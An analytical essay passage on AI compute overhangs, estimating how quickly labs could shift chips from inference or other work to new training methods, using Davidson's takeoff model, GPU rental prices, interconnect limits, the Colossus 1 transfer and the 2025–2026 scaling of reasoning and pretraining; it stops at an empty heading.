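If a forecast mentions a thousandfold jump in compute without stating the baseline, readers may overestimate the increase in compute for the best available model by a factor of a hundred.

Estimating how many copies of a finished model could run requires another baseline. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 GPUs and can run on about eight. On those numbers, the training chips alone could run 1,250 copies afterwards. The commenter adds that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The chips used to train the larger model could then run three times as many copies.

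AI Impacts also measures an overhang by how many orders of magnitude of training compute a leading lab could quickly add. The invented lab's factor of 10 is one order of magnitude, and its factor of 1.5 from idle chips is less than a fifth of one. A large jump factor doesn't guarantee a large jump in ability, though. AI Impacts considers what would happen if a lab immediately tried a run of 10²⁸ operations, far larger than any run at the time. At one extreme, ability depends on compute alone and the lab gets a correspondingly powerful model, while at the other, compute far beyond the size of past runs is almost entirely wasted. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

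Some waste is likely, partly because the lab lacks practice at the larger scale. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The lab should worry about this more for its factor of 1,000 than for its factor of 10. Its engineers have already kept 100,000 chips working together on one run, and most of what they learned will carry over. But nobody has tried the new method on even 10,000 chips, and some methods that work well at a small scale fail at a larger one. A cautious lab would try a few sizes in between, which takes time and so makes the jump less sudden.

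### Davidson's model: a rising share of the world's compute

The same idea appears on a world scale in Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson wants to know how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His answer depends on how fast the largest training run grows, which he measures in effective compute:

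effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

"Software" here means the quality of the training algorithms. If new algorithms need half as much arithmetic for the same result, effective compute doubles. Davidson then splits the last term in two:

dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on compute worldwide × fraction of the world's compute that goes to the largest run

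That fraction is the share s from the jump factor, with the whole world as the actor. Raising it makes the largest training run bigger even if nobody manufactures another chip. Davidson estimated in 2023 that it could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, and expected that room to shrink to one or two by 2030 as training runs grew.

In the model, the fraction of the world's compute used by the largest run starts to rise quickly when companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The fraction then grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap, and a few years after the wake-up it is around 10%.

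While the fraction is rising, the effective compute of the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold. Once the fraction reaches its cap, growth slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, and comes only from better software, cheaper computation and higher worldwide spending. The gain from reallocation is again a one-time gain, here spread over several years.

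Davidson's parameters are slightly inconsistent. He also gives the growth of the fraction as 72% a year, which is roughly a doubling because he states his growth rates as continuous ones. The overall speeds fit a doubling better than a tripling. A doubling adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to the 0.4 from other sources, for a total of 0.7, while a tripling would bring the total to almost 0.9.

How much the reallocation matters depends on how far AI has to go. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training one that can do 20% of them, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If raising the fraction supplies one of the four, crossing the gap still takes about eight years by his simple calculation. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, reallocation covers half of it and the crossing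 takes two to three years. These figures leave out the help that AI would give to AI research. With that help included, his full model gives a median of about three years over 10,000 simulations, and one run in ten takes less than about ten months. The runs that took under a year mostly combined a small gap with plenty of room to raise the fraction, or had AI doing much of the research by the time the crossing began.

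Davidson's fraction leaves out much of what the curve Q(c, T) records. It includes no price, because the model uses a wake-up date instead of a decision about what the chips' present work is worth. Davidson admits that his assumptions about investment are "hacky" and that he doesn't model the incentives behind them. The model also doesn't distinguish between chips that were idle before joining the largest run and chips that were busy. It does give experiments some value, since a shortage of compute for them can hold back software progress. Likewise, if the invented lab stopped all its experiments to do one enormous run, it would slow its search for the next improvement.

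The two cases differ most in timing. At a threefold rise each year, the fraction takes about two years to grow tenfold. The hypothetical lab needs only as long as it takes to reassign its chips, which could be a few weeks. Davidson's rate describes companies that build up to larger runs as they become convinced the runs are worth the money, and he explicitly excludes the discovery of new algorithmic paradigms. If a new method suddenly made a much larger run worthwhile, a single lab might complete its whole share of the increase within six months. So his model is good evidence that reallocation can be a large part of AI's growth, but because it assumes a smooth curve, it is weak evidence about whether a jump could be sudden.

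Recent figures suggest that one company could bring about much of the rise by itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. If 5% of that went to final training runs, as in the rough estimate above, those runs took between 0.5% and 0.75% of the world's compute. A single run would then have to grow by a little over two orders of magnitude to use all the compute in the world, a gap between Davidson's estimate for 2023 and his forecast for 2030. OpenAI could have closed more than half of that gap by putting its entire fleet into one run, which would have used 10% to 15% of the world's compute. Davidson's model reaches about that level a few years after the wake-up. To go further, OpenAI would have needed chips that other companies were using, and the five largest developers together probably had less than half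 of the total.

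## What does it cost to move a busy chip to a new training method?

When the invented lab moved 300,000 chips from customers to training, the only expense in the calculation was lost income, at $2,160 a chip. A real lab would also have to stop the old jobs and load new ones, connect the chips to one another, fit the new model into their memory and get its software to run on them. Some of these steps cost a few cents a chip, but others can keep a chip from being useful for a new method for months, however much the lab is willing to pay.

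### The work the chip was doing

For a chip that serves customers, the largest cost is usually the income it stops earning, which can be roughly estimated from rental prices. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and rents much of its compute to rivals. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, or about $3,850 a month per GPU ($5.30 an hour). Another SpaceX deal, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, comes to about $11.60 an hour per GPU, presumably because those chips are newer. At these prices, the lab's 300,000 chips would bring in between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion in 30 days, compared with $648 million in the earlier calculation.

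A company that uses its own chips for research bears the same cost, in the form of rental income it gives up. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out compute. Anthropic or Google might have paid to use any GPU that SpaceX's own researchers use. Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and has warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence.

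If other suitable chips are available, a lab can rent them to keep serving its customers. This saves money when the rent is less than the income the lab would otherwise lose. For a lab that earns about $2 for each dollar it spends on compute, as Anthropic did, renting replacements would cost about half as much as turning the customers away, if rents stayed the same.

### Stopping one job and starting another

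A lab can empty an inference chip quickly by sending new requests elsewhere and letting the chip finish the answers it is working on. Stopping a training job takes more care. Its software first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else the job needs to resume, and then shuts down so that the next job can load.

*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a test system of 64 GPUs, it took 63 seconds on average to save a job's checkpoint, stop the job, restart it on other servers and load the checkpoint. At $5.30 an hour, a minute of a GPU's time costs about nine cents. A job spread over 100,000 chips would surely take longer to start, but even if every chip sat idle for a day, the loss would be about $130 a chip, compared with $3,850 for a month of displaced work.

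A job stopped without a checkpoint has to start again from the beginning. Jobs without checkpoints were common at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Stopping one after ten days would waste about $1,280 in rent for each GPU.

### Chips that change jobs every day

The Chinese developer DeepSeek routinely moves chips between serving customers and research. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's own 2025 description of its inference system. Because demand is high during the day and low at night, DeepSeek runs inference on all the system's servers at the daytime peak and switches some of them to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours it described, inference used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server has eight H800 accelerators, so inference used 2,224 chips at the peak and about 1,814 on average. If research and training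 got the whole difference, they gained about 9,800 chip-hours that day.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At its busiest, DeepSeek's service used slightly more chips than that. If the servers were well enough connected, DeepSeek could have trained another model of V3's size just by suspending the service for the length of the run.

Chips move in both directions between research and serving customers. DeepSeek, for example, takes chips from its researchers every morning when customer demand rises.

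Moving these chips to training at night displaces little work because they would be mostly idle anyway. The switch is also easier because DeepSeek uses the same chips and number formats for serving its models as for training them. But this is weak evidence of how much work a move would displace at noon, when customers need every chip. Because the chips must return to serving each morning, they also suit short experiments better than a month-long training run, unless the run can continue as the number of chips changes.

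Software for this kind of lending existed before chatbots were popular. Li and colleagues built Aryl, a scheduler that decides which jobs run on which machines. ByteDance had separate GPUs for inference and training. In a week of October 2020, about 95% of the inference GPUs were in use at the busiest times but only about 65% on average, while training jobs often had to queue.

Aryl lends whole inference servers to training. The inference side decides how many to lend and when to recall them. To return servers, Aryl first shrinks the training jobs that can continue on fewer chips. If that doesn't free enough servers, it looks for the set whose return would interrupt the fewest jobs.

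The researchers tested Aryl in a simulation that replayed 15 days of ByteDance's records, with 50,390 training jobs, 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. The share of all GPUs in use rose from 52% to 66%, and the average wait for a training job fell from 51 minutes to 33. With lending but no jobs that could shrink or grow, the share in use was also 66% and the average wait was 37 minutes.

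These are solid gains, but they came from idle servers and many mostly modest jobs. At most 21% of the jobs could run on any type of GPU. The inference GPUs were also weaker. In the researchers' physical test, three inference servers had about the computing power of one training server. If each inference GPU counts as a third of a training GPU, ByteDance's 4,160 inference GPUs would equal about 1,400 training GPUs.

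Aryl's recent successors mostly lend chips for reinforcement learning, to generate rollouts, which are a model's attempts at tasks. A chip that has been used to answer customers' requests already runs nearly the program that rollouts need.

*ROSE* (2026) runs rollouts on GPUs while they are serving customers. According to *ModelLess* (2026), which presents a rival system, ROSE keeps both the customers' model and the model being trained loaded, and gives customers priority. If requests surge, it aborts the affected rollouts and sends them to other chips. RLBoost uses GPUs that it may lose at any moment, including spare production capacity. When it loses one, it moves the half-finished answers elsewhere.

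An inference chip keeps intermediate results for every conversation in a part of its memory called the KV cache. Keeping a large second model loaded would leave much less room for this cache, so the chip could handle less text at once. ModelLess therefore hands over a whole group of chips, with one model loaded at a time, which adds a delay of some seconds while the new model becomes active.

This suggests that how hard it is to move a chip depends on the new training method. If researchers found a better form of reinforcement learning that used most of its compute for rollouts, a lab could switch much of its inference fleet to it almost immediately. A better form of pretraining would need much closer coordination among the chips.

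### Links between chips

Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains that when many chips train one large model, the calculations within each step run in parallel, but the steps run one after another, and every GPU must share its results with all the others before the next step can start. One slow link can therefore delay the whole run.

Inference needs much smaller groups of accelerators. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* describes running DeepSeek's R1 model on two GB300s, a recent Nvidia accelerator. Engineers often use larger groups for efficiency, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a system with 96 H100s. But a company that serves customers with 96,000 accelerators could split them into a thousand groups of that size. These groups would never need to exchange data with each other, so the company has little reason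 to pay for fast links between them.

Links between sites can be slower still. The ROSE paper describes organisations that keep their serving chips in separate data centres, connected to the training site at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. A single server with eight H800s has 3,200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), sixteen times that of the fastest of those links.

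Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion parameters at two equal sites joined by one link of 200 gigabits per second. After each step, each site has to send the other one correction for every parameter. At two bytes per correction, that is 16,000 gigabits, which takes 80 seconds. If the calculations in a step take 20 seconds, each step lasts 100 seconds instead of 20. The two sites do twice as much work per step as one site would, but each step takes five times as long, so together they train at 40% of the speed of one site alone. At 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would take almost half an hour.

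This assumes that the chips do nothing useful during the exchange and that the sites synchronise after every step. If the sites synchronised only once every 50 steps, the chips would spend about 7% of their time waiting, but the two copies of the model would diverge between synchronisations and might learn less well.

A slow link is much less of a problem for rollouts. The training site has to send the latest parameters to the serving chips from time to time, but the chips send back mostly text. At one byte per parameter, sending a trillion parameters at 200 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds, and the serving chips can keep using the old parameters until the new ones arrive.

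A lab can also buy better links, which means new switches and cables and perhaps new fibre between buildings. Whether it can install them in a month matters more than what they cost. Some AI governance proposals would limit the networking at inference sites so that nobody could quickly use them to train a large model.

### Memory and number formats

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. To run a model, chips mainly need to store its parameters, which take up one byte each in an 8-bit number format or half a byte in a 4-bit one. To train it, they must also store the latest corrections to the parameters and running averages of past corrections, and a common recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter in all. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes about 16,000 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes per chip, that requires at least 200 chips, while running the model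 requires at least 13 in the 8-bit format or 7 in the 4-bit one. So a group of 16 chips that serves such a model comfortably can't train it without joining many other groups, and the combined groups need the fast links.

Number formats also affect speed. According to LMSYS, the H800 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. If a chip has been running a model in 8 bits and the new method only works reliably in 16, the switch halves the chip's peak speed.

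The type of chip can matter even more. The H20, an Nvidia accelerator that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs in very large numbers, has more memory than the H800, and faster memory, which suits it to generating answers one token at a time. But its peak speed with 8-bit numbers is only 296 trillion operations per second, and its servers have half the network capacity. For training that depends on arithmetic speed, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H800. A company with 100,000 H20s could run a large chatbot service and still have the equivalent of only about 15,000 H800s for a new training method of this kind.

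### Software and the people who write it

Even a suitable chip may run a new model very badly at first. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tracked how well AMD's accelerators ran DeepSeek's V4 model after its release. They did poorly in the first few days, but by day 26 AMD's engineers had improved performance more than a hundredfold without changing the hardware.

An owner of AMD chips who needed them within two days would have had less than one percent of the speed available to an owner who could wait until day 26. V4 was an extreme case, and Nvidia's more widely used software probably needs less work for most new models. But training software can be harder to get right than inference software, because a small arithmetic error may spoil the learning without causing a crash.

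Engineers' salaries add little to the cost per chip when a lab converts many chips. If a hundred engineers, each costing $1 million a year, spend three months moving a new method to another type of chip, the work costs $25 million. That is about $83 per chip for 300,000 chips, but $25,000 per chip for 1,000, which is several times the monthly rent for one of SpaceX's chips. A large lab can therefore afford conversions that would not be worthwhile for a small one.

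The curve Q(c, T) handles costs of this kind badly because it assigns each chip its own redirection cost, while new software costs almost the same for one chip as for a hundred thousand. Dividing the software cost equally among the chips is a reasonable fix, but the cost per chip then falls as more of them move.

Engineers' time is harder to buy. A lab may have only a few dozen people who understand its training software well enough to convert it, and if it hired a hundred more, they would not be ready next week. Teams may also have to negotiate, since ROSE notes that the reinforcement learning machines and the serving machines are often run by different teams within the same organisation. But those teams often share the software that runs the models, which is another reason rollouts can move to serving chips so easily.

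So far the new method has used the same kind of arithmetic as the old one. If it suited present chips badly, they would count for much less. Stratechery compares the H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, with Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip made from a whole silicon wafer. The WSE-3 has only 44 gigabytes but can read them about 6,000 times as fast. It produces answers very quickly but is poorly suited to training by present methods, because the links between such chips are weak. If somebody found a training method that spent nearly all its time fetching small pieces of data from memory, the WSE-3 might become the better chip for training, while GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for data. With a weight of 0.02, a million GPUs would count as 20,000, and developers would have to wait for factories to make more suitable chips. Researchers may be unlikely to discover such a method,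 though, because they test their ideas on the chips they have and could easily mistake an idea that runs fifty times too slowly for a bad one.

### Colossus 1

In May 2026 one of the largest groups of accelerators in the world went from one AI developer to another in about a month. xAI had built Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to develop its Grok models. Anthropic said it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and would have access within the month. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 May. Anthropic planned to use the chips to serve its paying subscribers, and it doubled some of their usage limits the same day.

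Ludlow (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that SpaceX had found the site much harder to use. The company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses as one cluster, but Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two. The connection suffered from latency, the delay before a message arrives, and ageing network equipment made it worse. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than having its engineers keep trying to fix the problem.

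Distance can explain only a small part of the delay, because light takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to travel 10 miles through optical fibre. These travel times add up if the chips exchange messages thousands of times in every step, but the old equipment was probably the bigger problem.

The chips were also mismatched. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, drawing on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, puts the mix at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. If every chip gets an equal share of each training step, the fast ones finish early and wait for the slow ones.

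Tom's Hardware connects this with xAI's reported utilization of 11%, but the mix of chips can't account for most of the unused capacity. If a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or an H200, the site has the speed of 250,000 H100s when every chip runs at full speed, and of 220,000 when the GB200s have to wait for the slower chips. The mismatch would then waste only about an eighth of the site's speed.

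Joining the old site to a new one, by contrast, could make a training run slower than using the new site alone. SpaceX built the other two campuses more uniformly around Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB200. A Blackwell site with 200,000 chips, again assuming each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would have the speed of 500,000 H100s. If SpaceX added the 220,000 chips of Colossus 1 and all 420,000 had to keep pace with the slowest, the joint cluster would have the speed of only 420,000 H100s.

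Giving the slower chips less work would help, but someone would have to write the software to do it. When Li and colleagues simulated training jobs that mixed types of GPU, they assumed that such jobs reached at most 70% of the ideal speed. Ideally, the joint cluster would match 750,000 H100s, with 500,000 from the new site and 250,000 from the old one. At 70% of that speed, it would match 525,000 H100s, only 25,000 more than the new site alone. Engineers may do better today, but even a perfect network wouldn't fix the mismatch in chip speeds.

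Serving customers avoids nearly all of these problems. Anthropic can run separate copies of a model on small groups of similar chips, so a group of H100s doesn't slow down a group of GB200s. It also had most of the software, because it already ran Claude, its AI model, on Nvidia GPUs. The 220,000 chips were easy to move to inference but hard to move to a training run across three sites, so each use needs its own curve. At a time limit of one month, Colossus 1 added its full size to the inference curve and perhaps nothing to the training curve.

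Sources disagree about how busy the Colossus 1 chips were before the deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes SpaceX as renting out unused capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, argues that SpaceX had no surplus and could not make the site work for its own models. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2, a newer site. If so, the transfer displaced little valuable work, and it is better evidence of how fast chips can be reassigned than of how much is lost by interrupting their work. Stratechery adds that the same GPUs had originally trained models, so they could presumably train another one on their own site. But SpaceX could not easily make them part of a larger system.

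### Cheap small clusters and expensive large ones

Rental prices may be starting to reflect the value of these links. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Musk said on 28 November 2026 that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper to rent, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, in some cases significantly.

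Large and small clusters can contain the same chips. The owner of a large, tightly connected cluster can rent it out in small pieces whenever that pays better, so large clusters should not stay much cheaper per chip than small ones. But the owner of twenty clusters of 5,000 GPUs in twenty towns can't offer a customer one cluster of 100,000. If joining them were cheap and quick, owners would do it to collect the higher rent for large clusters, and the price gap would close.

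A lasting gap in rental prices therefore gives a rough minimum for the cost of joining scattered chips. Suppose a GPU in a large cluster rents for $2 an hour more than the same GPU in a small one, and everyone expects this to last a year. Converting a small cluster would then earn its owner about $17,500 more per chip, before the cost of conversion. If nobody does it, conversion must cost more than that or take too long. For a training method that needs 100,000 connected chips, GPUs in small clusters would then be far along the curve, even if they were idle and their owners badly needed customers.

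Musk's statement can't supply such a number yet, because it covers only the direction of prices. In late November, a report on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, put SpaceX's new rent for small Blackwell clusters at $10 to $12 an hour per GPU, down from $15 or more. The new rent is about what Anthropic and Google pay in bulk. Small customers had been paying more per chip than large ones, as they do for most goods. Contracts also differ in length and age, which makes the comparison harder. Musk also sells large clusters, so he has an interest in saying they are in demand.

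If the divergence is real, it also helps a lab that owns a well-connected cluster and uses part of it for inference. Small clusters are good enough to serve many of the lab's customers, so as they get cheaper, the lab can rent some for inference and use more of its own cluster for training. Cheap small clusters therefore lower the cost of freeing large ones, even though nobody could join the small ones together.

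A week later, Musk publicly appealed for outside compute to run Grok's inference, so that all the capacity at Colossus 2 that SpaceX had not rented out could go to training, according to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026), a Chinese technology report. He would take only GB300s that were already running, from suppliers with adequate software and physical security.

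## What happened when a new method or a sudden surplus met installed chips?

In 2024 and 2025, AI developers moved large numbers of accelerators that were already in use to a new training method, and OpenAI may have done something similar in 2026. By contrast, when millions of graphics cards used for cryptocurrency fell idle within a day, few of them seem to have gone to AI.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

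In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model. Such models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and learn to do this well through reinforcement learning on hard problems. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions, and attributes the gain to a new algorithm, since OpenAI had not used much more training compute.

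The method therefore worked on a small amount of hardware. OpenAI never said how small, but DeepSeek's R1 model had benchmark scores very similar to o1's. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6×10²³ operations, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, that cost about $1 million, at a time when leading labs often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, which a company with 100,000 GPUs could supply in five hours.

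Some reasoning models needed even less. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute for this stage as its base model used for pretraining, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. But both companies had first trained their models on worked solutions, many written by other reasoning models, so these figures are a poor guide to how much compute the first developer of a reasoning model needs.

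The accelerators that could run the new method were already in use for pretraining, experiments and inference, but OpenAI still moved fast. It released o3 four months after o1, having trained it with ten times as much compute. That figure comes from a graph OpenAI showed when it announced o3. Epoch AI inferred that the graph covers only the reasoning stage, because an early version of o1 scored around 25% on a difficult mathematics competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very surprising if that compute also included pretraining.

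Some of the compute for reasoning would probably otherwise have gone to larger pretraining runs, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* suggests for GPT-5. New chips were also arriving throughout this period, and OpenAI has not said how much of the tenfold increase they supplied.

Compute for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months. The largest training runs already used more than 10²⁶ operations in total and were growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training would reach that scale perhaps within a year and then slow to the same fourfold pace. If o1 used as much compute for reasoning training as R1, then o3 used 6×10²⁴ operations. At tenfold growth every four months, reasoning training would have caught up with the largest runs about six months after o3 if those runs used 10²⁶ operations, or after nearly ten months if they used 5×10²⁶. This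 is an example of the 1/s ceiling, because a method's share of training compute can't keep multiplying once it is large.

xAI seems to have got there sooner. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, three months after o3, it said that it had run the model's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. An outside estimate in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is a little more cautious: reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

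The jump factor again depends on the baseline. Scaling the method from R1's 6×10²³ operations to 10²⁶ multiplies its compute by about 170. But a reasoning stage as large as pretraining only doubles a model's total training compute. Someone who tracked that total would have seen a modest increase in 2025 and missed the change in how developers used that compute.

Capabilities improved faster, though without a single leap. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The score rose by 4.4 points in the four months between o1 and o3. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much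 of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Logarithmic returns would explain the steady rise. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's published curves suggest that each tenfold increase in reasoning compute adds roughly the same amount to a model's score, at least in mathematics. If a developer increases reasoning compute tenfold every few months, its scores will therefore still rise in a straight line, but more steeply than before.

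It is less certain that the redirected chips caused the whole acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures, but within a few months developers had used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute per answer. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, so the result fits the view that reinforcement learning mattered.

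### Did growth slow as forecast?

Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. Grok 4 supports the forecast's timing, but the capability scores fit a slowdown less well. Tenfold growth every four months is three orders of magnitude a year, while fourfold growth a year is only 0.6 orders of magnitude. If reasoning compute had been the only cause of progress and returns were logarithmic, the yearly gain should have dropped to about a fifth once growth slowed. Epoch AI's scores, which run into 2026, still follow a straight line of 14 points a year.

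Either reasoning compute kept growing faster than expected or something else began driving progress. Epoch AI had allowed for the second possibility in its forecast, noting that better data or algorithms might have driven most of the early progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calls the gain from scaling up reinforcement learning a one-time effect that would bring forward, by less than a year, the longer-term trend in the length of tasks that models can complete.

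Anthropic's progress may show the same effect later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. The commenter asks why this shouldn't be the same expansion of reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers another explanation. According to the summary of its report on Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. AI agents were far more useful to researchers in late 2025 than in 2024, so the second break could have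 a cause that was not available for the first, though nostalgebraist has a point that two similar breaks invite a similar explanation.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI has recorded the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, the slower rate raises a model's typical probability for the right token by about 2% a year, and the faster rate raises it by about 17%.

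Reinforcement learning can't directly explain this because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning begins. The remaining explanations are better pretraining methods, more chips, and chips that OpenAI moved to pretraining from other work.

The published figures do not separate these causes. OpenAI's chart gives a date and a loss for each model but not its training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see on the horizontal axis. METR's two lines also leave out compute, so they show how fast the loss fell but not how much each cause contributed.

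A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. It assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, lowers the loss by the same amount. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining had been doubling every year before the break, it must now be growing 2^7.1-fold, or about 137-fold, a year. OpenAI's whole fleet grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, better methods and a larger share of the fleet for pretraining would together have to supply a further factor of 34 each year.

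But if effective compute had been growing by only 30% a year, because OpenAI was putting its effort into reinforcement learning and cheaper models, the new rate would be 1.3^7.1, or about 6.4-fold a year. Fourfold growth in the fleet, combined with a pretraining share 1.6 times as large, would account for all of that, so the slopes are also consistent with no improvement in methods.

GPT-4.5 gives some reason to think that the earlier rate was low by OpenAI's choice. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that this unusually large model from February 2025 has about the same loss on the chart as GPT-5.5 from 2026. OpenAI could therefore already reach that loss a year earlier by using more compute, but it then released smaller models with a higher loss. Part of the break in 2026 may be OpenAI's return to larger runs.

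The early part of the curve may also look flatter than it should. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If a text has a total loss of 500, its average loss is 0.50 when it is cut into 1,000 tokens but about 0.53 when it is cut into 950 longer ones, even though the model predicts the text equally well. A shift of that size would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes OpenAI's admission that the sample of held-out text is small.

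Because the test is made of OpenAI's code, a model trained on more code could also do better on this chart without improving as much at everything else. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous choices such as how much code to include in the training text.

gw offers the most specific account of redirected compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model with the code name Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's reading, OpenAI first solved the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, then applied those two years of ordinary human research, and finally used up a compute overhang in a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Large runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for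 at least one step up in size.

gw does not claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations have to beat it. It fits the dates fairly well, though the improvement on OpenAI's chart begins with GPT-5.3. If Spud was GPT-5.5, as press reports suggest, the loss had started to fall one model too early. gw also cites no figures for the chips.

According to an unconfirmed report from the news aggregator gentic.news, OpenAI halted its video generator Sora, and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney, to free compute for Spud. If the report is true, OpenAI was willing to accept a very high redirection cost for a better model. But according to the same report, Spud's pretraining was already complete and the compute was going to its launch, so Sora's chips probably served customers and did not improve Spud's pretraining loss.

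Better methods, which can include better data as well as new architectures, surely contributed something. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run, so the split could be quite different at OpenAI's scale.

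Even with complete records, it might be hard to separate a method's contribution from that of added compute, because many methods work better with more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. If a lab adopts it at the smaller scale and then moves to the larger one, the gain credited to the method is 1.1 times if measured at the start, with the rest attributed to compute, but 4 times if measured at the end.

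A method that helps only at large scale matters for overhangs because it gives a company a new reason to move chips. The better method and the redirected compute are then parts of one event. That may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, but the jump factor is unknown. The improvement in capabilities is easier to see. As Lorica observes, falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

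### Ethereum's idle graphics cards

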